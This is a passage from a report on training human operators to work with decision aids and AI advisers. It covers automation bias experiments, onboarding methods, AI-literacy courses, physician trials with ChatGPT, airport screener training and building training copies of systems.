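A briefing worked in this experiment, while the Berlin students needed experience. But the Berlin students who only heard a warning were told just that the aid might fail and that they should check it. A similar instruction to check achieved little in the crew experiment as well. The successful briefing also described the mistakes that people make with such aids. The results therefore don't conflict, but neither experiment compared this fuller explanation with practised failures, so they don't show which is better. An explanation takes a few minutes,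 so a course can easily include both.

It is unclear why the explanation helped with wrong instructions but not with unannounced events. Reminders may be part of the reason. A wrong instruction appears on the screen at a definite moment, when a trainee can remember the briefing and look at the gauges. An unannounced event gives no such reminder, so the trainee has to monitor everything all the time. This would suggest that omission errors need practice more than commission errors do. However, a well-timed reminder can't be the whole explanation, because the word "Verify" also appeared at the right moment and had no effect.

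### How far the results apply to real operators

All the Berlin participants were students working with one simulator, and most groups in the experiments had between 10 and 22 members. Manzey and colleagues note that engineering students resemble the people who operate such systems, but that in real work the effects of experience build up over months or years. The longest interval between training and testing in any of these experiments was a week, so none of them shows how an operator will behave three months after go-live.

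The simulated aids also failed far more often than most employers would accept. In the experiment on missed faults, the aid failed on three of the 14 faults in the test, so students who had learned to watch for misses soon needed to do so. Operators of a better aid might check hundreds of cases before catching one error. It is encouraging that the students who kept checking did so through 20 correct diagnoses, but this doesn't show that operators would keep checking through hundreds.

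Professionals may also start with less automation bias than students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments with AI advice and found the strongest automation bias among online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake. In the four studies without automation bias, experts were doing tasks that suited their expertise. If the same is true of operators, practice with the aid's failures has less bias to correct in them than in students. But the radiologists in the first section were also experts doing their own kind of work, and wrong advice misled them badly.

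Nobody appears to have replicated the Berlin training experiments in 2025 or 2026. The next section covers trials with doctors using language models, which are closer to the aids that many employers are now buying. For alarm and diagnosis systems, the evidence is good enough to justify an hour or two of staged failures, which cost little and probably help. It does not justify replacing another safeguard, such as a second examination of difficult cases, with this training.

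### Choosing the failures for a course

The instructor has to select or invent cases on which the aid fails, because trainees may not see a failure in ordinary practice. In the worked example in the previous section, the aid missed ten threats in 10,000 cases. A trainee who practised on 100 ordinary cases would have less than a one in ten chance of seeing a miss.

The table of decisions from the task analysis shows which kinds are needed. For the baggage scanner, the exercises might look like this:

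| Failure | Practice case | What the instructor explains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The aid misses a threat | A bag with an explosive and no rectangle | Where the explosive was and which features gave it away |
| The aid marks something harmless | A rectangle around a block of cheese | What suggests that it is cheese, and what the airport's alarm rule still requires |
| The aid marks the wrong object | A rectangle around a bottle, with an explosive elsewhere in the bag | Why the screener has to search the rest of the bag as well |
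| The detection software stops | A run of bags without marks, including a test object it ought to mark | When the screener could first have noticed |

If there isn't time to cover every kind of failure, the employer should begin with those that would do the most harm and that operators are least likely to discover in live work. For a scanner, those are missed explosives. The ranking could be different for a control room, where a missed fault soon shows up on other instruments but a wrong repair may make matters worse.

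One or two failures of each kind seem a sensible minimum. A single false diagnosis changed how thoroughly students checked over the next two hours, and two missed faults were enough to have an effect in the other experiment. The Berlin experiments didn't compare different numbers of failures, so a third or fourth might help further.

Staging too many failures would give trainees good reason to ignore the aid. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time may leave people worse off than having no aid. Two examples each of the three kinds of wrong output in the table make six failures. If the aid is to be right in at least 80% of practice cases, as it was when it missed two faults in ten, the set needs at least 30 bags. The time this takes depends heavily on how long each case lasts. Screening 30 bags takes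 minutes, but 30 cases in AutoCAMS, where students practised on ten faults an hour, would take three hours. Even 80% may be well below the aid's real accuracy, and the instructor has to tell trainees this.

Failures should come after trainees can do the task without the aid. Someone who can't diagnose faults by hand will learn from a false diagnosis only that the aid can't be trusted. The Berlin students all learned manual diagnosis first. They had also seen the aid work correctly before the early failure, which fits Barnett's advice to let new users benefit from an aid before making it fail, although no experiment here compared one order with another. The wait should not be long, because early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour, according to research reviewed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

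The failures within a session should be unpredictable, because trainees who notice that the aid always fails on the last case will check only that one. They should know beforehand that the aid will sometimes be wrong, as all the Berlin students did, so that they don't take the exercise for a trap. Since nobody tested the effect beyond a week, it would be prudent to repeat one failure of each kind some time after go-live, and also shortly before it if the main course took place a month earlier.

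Feedback has to follow soon after each failure, because trainees who never learn that they missed one are practising the mistake. The instructor should show which evidence contradicted the aid and ask what the trainee saw when looking at it. If the trainee opened the right reading but can't say what it showed, the problem is attention, and more instruction about which readings to open won't solve it.

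Feedback can also make trainees too distrustful. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants learned immediately how well they had done with an aid whose reliability changed during the experiment. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow the changes in reliability. People often expect automation to be perfect, so they weigh its errors heavily and tend to underestimate an imperfect aid. An hour of training on carefully chosen failures could easily strengthen that tendency.

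The Berlin researchers' training experiments would not have revealed this, because they counted the false diagnoses that students accepted but not the correct ones that students rejected. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test must measure both catching the AI's errors and leaving its correct output alone. The same holds for practice. After each session, the instructor should count how much wrong advice each trainee accepted and how much correct advice each trainee rejected. A trainee who accepts less wrong advice but rejects more correct advice may only have become more suspicious, and needs practice on cases where the aid is right and the evidence shows why.

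## Teaching when an AI system's advice can be trusted

In the AutoCAMS experiments, the researchers chose when the aid would fail and could describe each failure in a few words. Many newer aids are AI models that learn from examples, and their failures are harder to describe. Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to recognise a tumour or a traffic light, so nobody can work out from its design where it will go wrong. Its errors still tend to cluster because it treats similar cases in similar ways, but developers don't choose the clusters, and there may be no everyday word for the cases in them.

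In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an AI model to look for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The model was correct on 78% of the images overall, but on 90% of those with more than five traffic lights and only 62% of those with one to four. That breakdown is hard to use because an operator who can already count the traffic lights doesn't need a detector. A useful lesson has to describe the doubtful cases by something the operator can see before knowing the answer.

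The researchers, at MIT and a laboratory it shares with IBM, developed software that finds such regions and turns them into onboarding lessons. The models they used are now obsolete, but the method shows what an employer would need in order to teach operators a system's weak spots.

### How the MIT method builds its lessons

The method starts with cases for which the researchers know the right answer. People judge each case without the AI and then with it, pressing a button when they want to adopt its answer. Each record contains the right answer, the person's own answer, the AI's answer and whether the person used the AI. For the traffic lights, 25 people supplied the decisions. The cases must be new to the AI, because a model usually does better on the examples it learned from, and lessons built on those would make it look more accurate than it is.

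The software then works out whether each person should have used the AI. It treats using the AI as the better choice only if the AI was right and the person, working alone, was wrong. Otherwise, including when both were right or both were wrong, it treats ignoring the AI as the better choice.

Next, the software looks for groups of similar cases in which people's habits cost them accuracy. It scores each group by how much people would gain from following one simple rule throughout the group:

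*gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule*

Suppose a group contains 100 images of roads at night. The AI gets 90 of them right and people working alone get 70 right, but people use the AI's answer for only 20. If they pick those 20 more or less at random, they will get about 74 images right: 18 of the 20 where they use the AI and 56 of the other 80. If they followed the rule "use the AI at night", they would get 90 right, a gain of 16. If they were already using the AI for every night image, the gain would be zero and the rule would not be worth teaching. The method therefore looks for groups of images where people have mistaken habits about using the AI, which are not always the groups where the AI makes most of its mistakes.

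To judge similarity, the software turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images or texts with similar content. A region is every case within a certain distance of a central point. The list includes the AI's answer, so a region could be, for example, dark images in which the AI reports no traffic light. The software adjusts the centre, the size of the region and the weight of each number until it finds the largest gain. Then it looks for another region that adds to the gain from the earlier ones. In one of the researchers' tests, each region had to hold between 1% and 20% of the cases, and the same choice had to be the better one for at least 80% of the cases in it. Operators carry on as before with cases outside every region.

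A region is only a set of numbers, so a language model describes it in words. The model receives captions for 15 cases inside the region and five outside, and drafts a description that separates them. The software then looks for a case outside the region that fits the description well and one inside that fits it badly, and the language model uses both to improve the draft. In the researchers' example, a region contained night-time images of highways without cars. The first draft mentioned highways, night and weather, but left out the empty road because captions seldom mention things that are absent. After the software found a counterexample, a busy city street at night, later drafts specified a road without much traffic.

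This step matters because people are poor at finding the pattern themselves. In an earlier version of the method, participants saw examples and wrote their own descriptions. Only half described the regions accurately, and those who did performed significantly better afterwards.

The teaching starts with a few practice cases and a one-page card, which lists what the AI takes in and puts out, what data it learned from, and how accurate it and people are. Each lesson then covers one region:

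1. The trainee judges a case from the region, with the AI's answer on the screen.
2. The trainee learns whether that judgement was right and whether the AI was right.
3. The trainee reads the description of the region, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, and how accurate people and the AI are in it, and can look through more examples.

At the end, the trainee repeats every lesson that began with a wrong answer.

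### A gain on one task and none on the other

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on the traffic-light images and on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, answered each exam question and gave a one-sentence explanation. Everyone who worked with an AI saw the card first, so the comparison measures what the lessons added to the card. For test cases that fell in one of the regions, some participants also saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

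| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, after the card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the card and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Card and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, people with the AI did slightly worse than either people or the AI alone until they had the lessons, which raised their score by 5.4 points. They also became faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8. The gain in score is statistically significant, but its cause is less clear. Another group practised on cases from regions that a rival method had found, and learned only whether they and the AI had been right. They scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the group that had the lessons. The researchers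 attribute the difference to the regions their own method found. But chance could easily produce a difference that small between groups of about 50 people, so ordinary practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

The lessons did not improve performance on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn because the AI was so much better than they were that using it was usually right. Its explanations also often expressed uncertainty, so people could see when to be careful. The recommendations alone seem to have lowered the score by about five points and added six seconds per question, although the drop in score was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

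This suggests that lessons about the regions where the aid can be trusted are most likely to help when operators and the aid are about equally good but make different mistakes. When the aid is much better almost everywhere, the lessons may add little to simply telling operators so.

The participants were paid online workers who took the test straight after the lessons, so the experiment doesn't show whether trained professionals would benefit or how long they would remember the regions. Such material can also easily mislead. The card gave people's average accuracy as 72%, six points below the AI's, but the people who later did the task alone scored 78.5%. An employer should measure its own operators' accuracy before telling them how they compare with the aid.

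The method also needs many examples of the aid's errors. An aid that is wrong in 22% of cases will make about 220 mistakes in 1,000, enough to show where they cluster, but one that is wrong in 1% will make only about ten, too few to show much of a pattern. Employers with very accurate aids would need tens of thousands of past cases with known answers, as well as operators' decisions on a good sample of them. Collecting those decisions takes operators away from live work before the course begins. A new version of the model may make different mistakes, and the employer would then have to check whether the old lessons still hold.

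### Onboarding research in 2025 and 2026

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a broader, three-stage form of onboarding. Users first practise on selected failures and on pairs of cases in which a small change reverses the model's prediction. They then learn when to intervene, using a card that lists when to trust the system, when to double-check it and where not to use it. Once the system is in use, new failures go into the training material. This last stage partly solves the problem of scarce errors, since an employer can start with a short list of failures and extend it. The framework draws on earlier research, and Lee does not report a trial of it.

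Lee also proposes measuring how strongly people's acceptance of advice depends on whether it is correct. Suppose trainees accept 90% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice before a course, and 70% and 20% afterwards. The difference is 50 points both times, so they have become more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.

While the MIT lessons teach where to rely on the AI, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, tried to teach good working habits. Their participants studied ship movements with a machine-learning aid. At first, the researchers required them to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. When participants could choose, they did less of both, but still performed better than in trials without the aid. Some of that improvement may come from having the aid. The finding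 that participants did less as soon as the requirement ended is probably more useful to an employer, because it suggests that a supervisor will have to check whether operators keep the habits from the course in live work.

An AI system may also be able to teach people the task itself. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a paper on cancer diagnosis, argues that people who see a model's predictions in training understand the task more accurately and can then evaluate the model's later predictions better. An experiment from November 2026, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, tested a claim close to the first part of this argument, that seeing a model's probabilities improves people's judgement when they no longer have the model.

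The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They practised with a model that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the model's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, so most were close to certain. A third saw only its verdicts.

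Only the group with the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, meaning their stated certainty more closely matched how often they were right. Their calibration error fell by about a third. They did not become better than the other groups at recognising cancerous cells, so they had mainly learned to be less sure of themselves. This could help an operator decide when to defer to an aid, but the experiment did not test that. The cautious probabilities also gave a false picture of the model, so a course that used them would have to tell trainees how accurate the aid really is.

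### General AI-literacy courses

Employers can avoid most of this work by buying a general AI-literacy course, which explains how AI systems work, what mistakes they typically make and how to question their output. The same course serves every system and needs no record of anyone's decisions, but it can't teach operators which cases this aid gets wrong. People who know only that an AI makes mistakes may start rejecting more of its advice.

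This seems to have happened in an Estonian experiment reported in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). Puppart and Aru randomly gave 36 students in their last year of school one of two texts. The short text introduced ChatGPT in general terms. The full text, which took students about four minutes, also explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. All the students then solved eight mathematical puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT, and four of the recommendations were wrong.

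| | Short text | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct recommendations (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. By Lee's measure, the full text made students worse at telling good advice from bad. Students who read the short text accepted correct recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 14 points for those who read the full text.

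A course that makes operators this suspicious does more harm the more often the aid is right. When half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong, students correctly accepted or rejected them 62% of the time after the short text and 57% after the full one. If ChatGPT had been right nine times in ten and the students had behaved in the same way, the figures would have been 77% after the short text and 62% after the full one.

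The experiment was small, and it probably exaggerates under-reliance. When students rejected a recommendation, the researchers removed that answer from the options. Students who rejected a correct recommendation because they preferred to solve the puzzle alone therefore counted as under-relying, even if they would have reached the same answer. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. One of those texts warned people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, which at least gave them a reason to doubt it more in some cases than in others.

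Simply telling people to be sceptical does no better. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau (2025) in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Asking participants to question every piece of advice hardly changed how they used it, and performance tended to fall slightly. Participants noticed anyway that the advice had got worse and trusted the AI less, and their trust did not fully recover when the advice improved.

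The effect of training may also depend on how trainees rate their own ability. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial on people who had misjudged their ability at a task. Those who had overrated themselves came to rely on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underrated themselves came to rely on it less appropriately. The effect across both groups combined was not significant. An average result can therefore hide harm to trainees who underrate themselves. Instructors could identify them by asking everyone in the class to estimate their own score on practice cases before seeing the actual score.

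Longer teaching with practice has had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work and fail. In small groups, the pupils predicted whether a question would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and rewrote the question if necessary. Two days later, they did six science exercises with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

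| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was incomplete | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used the suggested question when it was complete | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up after using an incomplete question | 27.9% | 59.2% |

The pupils from the workshop became choosier mainly about the incomplete questions, rather than rejecting everything more often. They judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got modestly better marks. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, which could have made the workshop look better or worse than it was.

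The studies differ in too many other ways to show that practice works and reading doesn't. The pupils could question the chatbot again, whereas the Estonian students saw a fixed answer and had to accept or reject it. An operator with an explosives scanner is in the same position as the Estonian students. For an aid like that, a general course can at best introduce the cases the operator will have to judge.

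### Doctors who had already completed a course

A long course probably doesn't solve the problem, judging by three randomised trials that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues have run in Pakistan. All the doctors in the trials had already trained in using language models.

The clearest evidence comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors in this trial had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who didn't know each doctor's group scored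 the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and their proposed next steps.

Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average on those cases would have been about 62%, 23 points lower than with sound advice. Nobody had to use the recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

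Automation bias does not explain all of that gap. A doctor who recognised bad advice and ignored it still lacked the good advice that the other group received, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group given no recommendations would have shown how much of the gap came from following bad advice.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether, or how much, the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have scored 60% with the flawed recommendations, which would mean the course helped a great deal, or they might have scored the same 73% as the trained doctors. To find out, researchers would have to assign doctors to the course at random, then give trained and untrained doctors the same mixture of sound and flawed advice.

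The same limitation applies to an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Its 58 doctors had also taken a 20-hour course, and half of them could use ChatGPT as well as conventional resources. Those with ChatGPT scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for the others, and both groups took about the same time per case. ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, which suggests that they rejected or overlooked some good advice. But doctors did better than ChatGPT in 31% of cases, according to a notice about the study from LUMS, the researchers' university. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and details of context that the AI seems to have missed.

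Together, the two trials suggest that doctors with this kind of training can accept too much wrong advice and underuse good advice. A general course on language models could easily leave both problems unsolved.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 American doctors who had received no special training in using the model. Those with access to it scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The trained Pakistani doctors gained nearly 29 points. Training may explain some of the difference between the two results, but it is impossible to tell how much, because the American doctors already scored 74% without the model and had much less room to improve than doctors who scored 43%. The trials also used different versions of the model.

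The third trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), left the training unchanged and varied what doctors saw on the screen. The researchers gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Doctors needed at least ten hours of structured training to enter, according to a listing on the trial site DecenTrialz. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings.

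Doctors who saw these prompts, or nudges, scored 7.6 points higher. The margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small or quite large. The score covers sound and flawed recommendations together, so a rise could come from catching more errors, using more of the good advice, or both.

This result seems to contradict the MIT experiment, in which recommendations to use or ignore the AI did not reliably help. One difference is that the MIT software judged a case by the region it fell in, while the Pakistani nudges rated the individual recommendation. Such a rating gives operators information that no course could have taught beforehand, and it doesn't take them away from live work. But operators may come to rely on the traffic light as uncritically as they relied on the original advice. If all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green when it should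 be red, so training would have to include such a case.

### Training without a known right answer

All these lessons and trials depend on somebody knowing the right answer, and in some jobs nobody knows it even years later. Without that answer, the MIT software can't determine whether a person should have used the AI, and an instructor can't tell a trainee whether accepting a piece of advice was a mistake.

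In child welfare, someone reports that a child may be in danger, and a worker decides whether the agency should investigate. An AI model can help by predicting an event that the agency will later record, such as the child being taken into care. But even a perfect prediction of that event would not settle what the worker should do. A family may urgently need help even if the child will stay at home, and whether a child goes into care depends partly on what the agency does after the call. If the agency doesn't investigate, it may never learn what was happening. A trainer who marked decisions against the agency's records would be teaching workers to predict the agency's behaviour.

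*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that training for such jobs should aim instead at critical use, the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against information that the operator has and the model lacks. For example, a model may use only administrative records, while the worker has also heard the caller describe the child's injuries and who is looking after the child now. A worker who overrides a low score because of that description is using the model critically, even if nobody finds out whether the decision was best.

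In a randomised online experiment, people new to the work practised screening reports with an AI's predictions. The practice was quick and did not affect any real families. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they used the written accounts of each case, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its predictions.

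Matching experienced workers' judgments is a weaker standard than being right. Experienced workers may share prejudices about certain families, and training that rewards agreement with them would pass those prejudices on. It may still be the best standard available, as long as the employer has several experienced workers judge the practice cases separately and discusses any cases they disagree on.

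An instructor can also grade trainees' reasoning instead of their decisions. After each practice case, trainees could write down what information the model probably used, what relevant information they have that it lacked, and which decision that extra information supports. A trainee who always agrees with the model and never mentions anything it lacked has probably stopped judging cases independently, while one who overrides it for reasons already in its data may be counting the same evidence twice. The exercise needs only past cases with the names removed, so workers can do it without touching the system that handles real reports.

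## Training away from the live system: courses, training copies and simulators

Workers whose aid only produces a score can get enough practice from past cases on paper. Most operators also need to practise finding the evidence on the aid's screens before the next case arrives. They can practise some of this in a computer-based course, which shows them cases and marks their answers. A training copy adds the real screens by duplicating the aid in a form that cannot affect live work. A full simulator also reproduces the workplace around the aid. Like classroom teaching, all of these leave the live equipment free, but someone still has to cover the trainees' work while they are away.

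| Method | What it teaches well | What it costs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom teaching | What the aid is for, how often it errs, the rules for alarms and overrides | An instructor, and a whole class away from work at once | Practice in realistic conditions |
| Computer-based course | Recognising many kinds of case, with an answer after each | A large library of cases; operators can train singly in short sessions | The rest of the job, and often the aid itself |
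| Training copy | Finding evidence on the real screens, checking the aid and overriding it | Building the cases, and updating the copy whenever the live system changes | Colleagues, other equipment and time pressure, unless an instructor adds them |
| Full simulator | Working as a team while a situation develops, including failures too dangerous to stage in live work | A replica of the workplace and people to run it | Real consequences, and usually the long periods when nothing happens |

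Classroom courses often work poorly as the main preparation. Wilbanks and Aroke, writing about hospital record systems, argue that such courses fail to make people proficient because they leave out the conditions of real work. Learning on the job includes those conditions but distracts staff from their patients.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) relied heavily on classroom teaching when it introduced a new electronic record system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020. A record system is more than a decision aid, but it holds much of the evidence doctors need to check an aid's advice. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Training Deficiencies with VA's New Electronic Health Record System* (2021) describes courses of 12 to 28 hours that concentrated on which button to press, an approach hospital managers called "button-ology". When staff asked how to handle situations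 from their own work, instructors often put the question aside and never answered it.

Two to three months after go-live, 65% of the staff who answered the inspectors' survey said they had difficulty moving between the system's applications. Only 5% gave favourable answers to all four questions about basic tasks. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and the pandemic had disrupted both the training and the hospital, so the survey can't show how much of the trouble came from the courses.

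### X-Ray Tutor and objects the screeners had not seen

Computer-based courses have better evidence behind them, at least for airport screening. In X-Ray Tutor, screeners judge images of bags, click on anything dangerous and learn immediately whether they were right. The first threats are shown from an easy angle. As a screener improves, the software rotates the threats, hides them behind other objects and puts them in fuller bags. A 20-minute session covers 150 to 300 images.

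Researchers tested X-Ray Tutor with 372 screeners at two European airports. About half used it for roughly 20 minutes a week, while the others used a conventional course, a different one at each airport. Everyone took the same test before the training and after three and six months. The X-Ray Tutor groups improved greatly at both airports. The conventional groups showed no measurable improvement at one airport and a small improvement at the other, although both conventional courses were in use at many airports. An employer therefore can't judge a course by the hours operators spend on it.

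Detection improved most for homemade bombs and least for knives. Screeners initially found homemade bombs much harder to detect than guns, but after six months of X-Ray Tutor they detected them at least as well as guns. All the bombs in the test had wires, a detonator, a trigger and a power source as well as explosive, so the result may not hold for a plain block of explosive.

Half of the threats in the test never appeared in X-Ray Tutor, though each was similar in shape to one that did. At the first airport, scores after three months had risen by about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of the spread in scores) for the practised objects and 0.9 for the others, so the screeners had clearly learned more than a set of pictures. But because the new objects resembled the practised ones, this does not show that the screeners would recognise a bomb of an unfamiliar design. Other researchers had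 found that performance fell sharply when new objects from the same category replaced the practised ones.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of X-Ray Tutor. Only the X-Ray Tutor group had practised with the screen layout used in the test. The researchers had records of that group's training hours, but they relied on the authorities and security companies for the other group's.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluation of CBT for increasing threat detection performance in X-ray screening*, Schwaninger and Hofer (2004) set a stricter test by always using bombs that their 72 screeners had not seen before. They divided 64 bombs into four sets, which four groups of screeners practised in different orders. They tested each group on a set just before the group began practising with it. After an average of 28 sessions, or about nine hours spread over six months, the screeners'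 detection score had risen by 71%.

That score, called d′, takes false alarms into account:

*d′ = z(share of threats found) − z(share of harmless bags held)*

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A screener who finds 90% of threats and holds 11% of harmless bags scores 2.51. One who finds 90% but holds 78% of harmless bags scores only 0.51, because it takes little skill to catch most threats by holding most bags.

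The 71% improvement is in the d′ score, not in the share of bombs found. If a screener always holds 10% of harmless bags, for example, a 71% rise in d′ from 1.5 to 2.56 increases the share of threats found from 59% to 90%. The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking the tests. Screeners are unlikely to have learned to recognise bombs at work, because they almost never meet one there. A later analysis of 5,717 screeners over four years also found that test scores improved strongly with X-Ray Tutor training.

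These results all come from tests, but there is some evidence that such tests reflect live work. One comparison found that screeners had similar d′ scores on a test in which half the bags contained threats and at work, where about 2% did because the airport added fictional ones. However, a similar d′ does not guarantee that screeners find the same share of threats. People who rarely see a threat become less willing to report one, and a course can teach them what a bomb looks like without preparing them for this. If the screener with a d′ of 2.56 became reluctant enough to hold only 1% of harmless bags, the share of threats found would drop from 90% back to 59%.

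### How much training a new machine demands

An employer replacing a machine has to decide how much of the operators' existing skill still applies. Newer baggage scanners produce 3D images instead of 2D ones, and screeners can rotate them or view them slice by slice. Some regulators have considered requiring extensive extra training before screeners switch to 3D.

Researchers examined this with 84 professional screeners of hold baggage. Half worked with 2D images, and the other half had used 3D images for an average of 19 months. Each screener took a test with either 2D or 3D images of 256 bags, half of which contained a bomb.

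The 2D screeners detected bombs about as well in 3D images as in their usual ones, even though the 3D images were less sharp. The researchers concluded that these screeners did not need extensive, specific training. However, two weeks before the test, everyone had judged 64 images of each type in a practice session lasting less than 40 minutes. The result therefore supports giving screeners a short introduction to the new images, but not skipping training altogether.

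The 2D screeners were also slower in 3D, taking about 12 seconds to check a harmless bag instead of eight. An employer should allow for this after go-live, although a better detector may offset it by sending screeners fewer harmless bags. The researchers estimate that, in every 1,500 bags, an older machine sends 525 harmless ones to a screener and a 3D machine sends 225. Even at the slower pace, checking the 225 would take 45 minutes, compared with 70 minutes for the 525.

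Screeners with 3D experience did better with both types of image, averaging a d′ of 2.05 compared with 1.72 for the 2D screeners. The researchers think working in 3D gives people a fuller mental picture of objects. That is plausible, but the screeners had not been randomly assigned to their usual machines, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

The study tested whether people could read the new images, which is only part of using the new aid. In hold-baggage screening, screeners see only the bags that the detector has marked, so the study did not test whether they would overlook a threat that the detector had failed to mark. It also did not require them to learn what the new detector tends to get wrong. An employer could reasonably shorten the lessons on reading images and use the time to teach those errors.

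### Building a training copy

To practise with the new aid's errors, operators need the aid itself or a faithful copy. A training copy should have the same software version and settings as the live system, most importantly the same alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more threats but causes more false alarms, so operators who practised at a different threshold from the live system's would learn the wrong error rates. The copy should also give each trainee the permissions they will have at work. The Spokane hospital had to assign its staff to more than 300 user roles, and mistakes sent some people to the wrong courses.

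The practice cases should be realistic past cases with known outcomes. The team has to remove the names, the outcome and anything recorded after the decision. It should then run each case through the current version of the aid, because a stored answer may have come from an older version. Cases with known outcomes are not always typical. Airport staff know what was in the bags they searched, but much less about the bags they cleared. The set therefore also needs some ordinary cases that several experienced operators have examined separately.

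Instructors can plant errors in the case or in the aid's output. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues planted errors in the case in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (2014). They created records for two simulated intensive-care patients in a copy of a hospital's record system, with hourly vital signs, laboratory results and staff notes. Each record contained 14 safety problems, such as an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function.

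Past cases that the aid gets wrong are better training examples of its errors than correct answers altered by hand. An invented error may be more obvious than a real one, or of a kind the aid never makes. If the instructor has to invent one, somebody who knows the aid should check that it is believable.

The team also needs to know how hard the cases are, or it can't tell whether trainees have improved or just had easier cases. Schwaninger and Hofer asked eight expert screeners to rate 4,000 images and used the ratings to set 16 difficulty levels for each bomb. Stephenson and colleagues tried out their second case on several trainees before using it. First-time participants later found 39% of the problems in each patient's record, so the two cases were about equally hard.

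The training copy must have no connection to live data or outputs. It needs its own database, and its orders, messages and alarms must not reach a real pharmacy, printer or pager. The team should test this by placing an order in the copy and checking that nothing arrives at any of these. A permanent label on every screen helps trainees see which system they are using.

Trainees need separate copies of each case that the instructor can reset. The VA reserved its training copy for scheduled classes because someone practising elsewhere might have changed a record that a class was using. As a result, staff had nowhere to practise between their course and go-live, and several told the inspectors that this left them unprepared.

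Most of the cost is people's time. *Developing an Informatics Curriculum*, by Orenstein, Rasooly and colleagues, describes a case of a newborn with jaundice whose record also contained signs of a dangerous infection. Building that one case took about 25 hours of senior trainee doctors' time and eight hours of technical work, and each session then needed at least two instructors for 90 minutes. Only eight of the 17 new doctors noticed the worrying vital signs, which exposed a gap in the training. Building 30 such cases would take about 1,000 hours, whereas a library of bag images is much cheaper per case. An employer with complicated cases will have to choose a few that each contain several problems.

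### When the copy no longer matches

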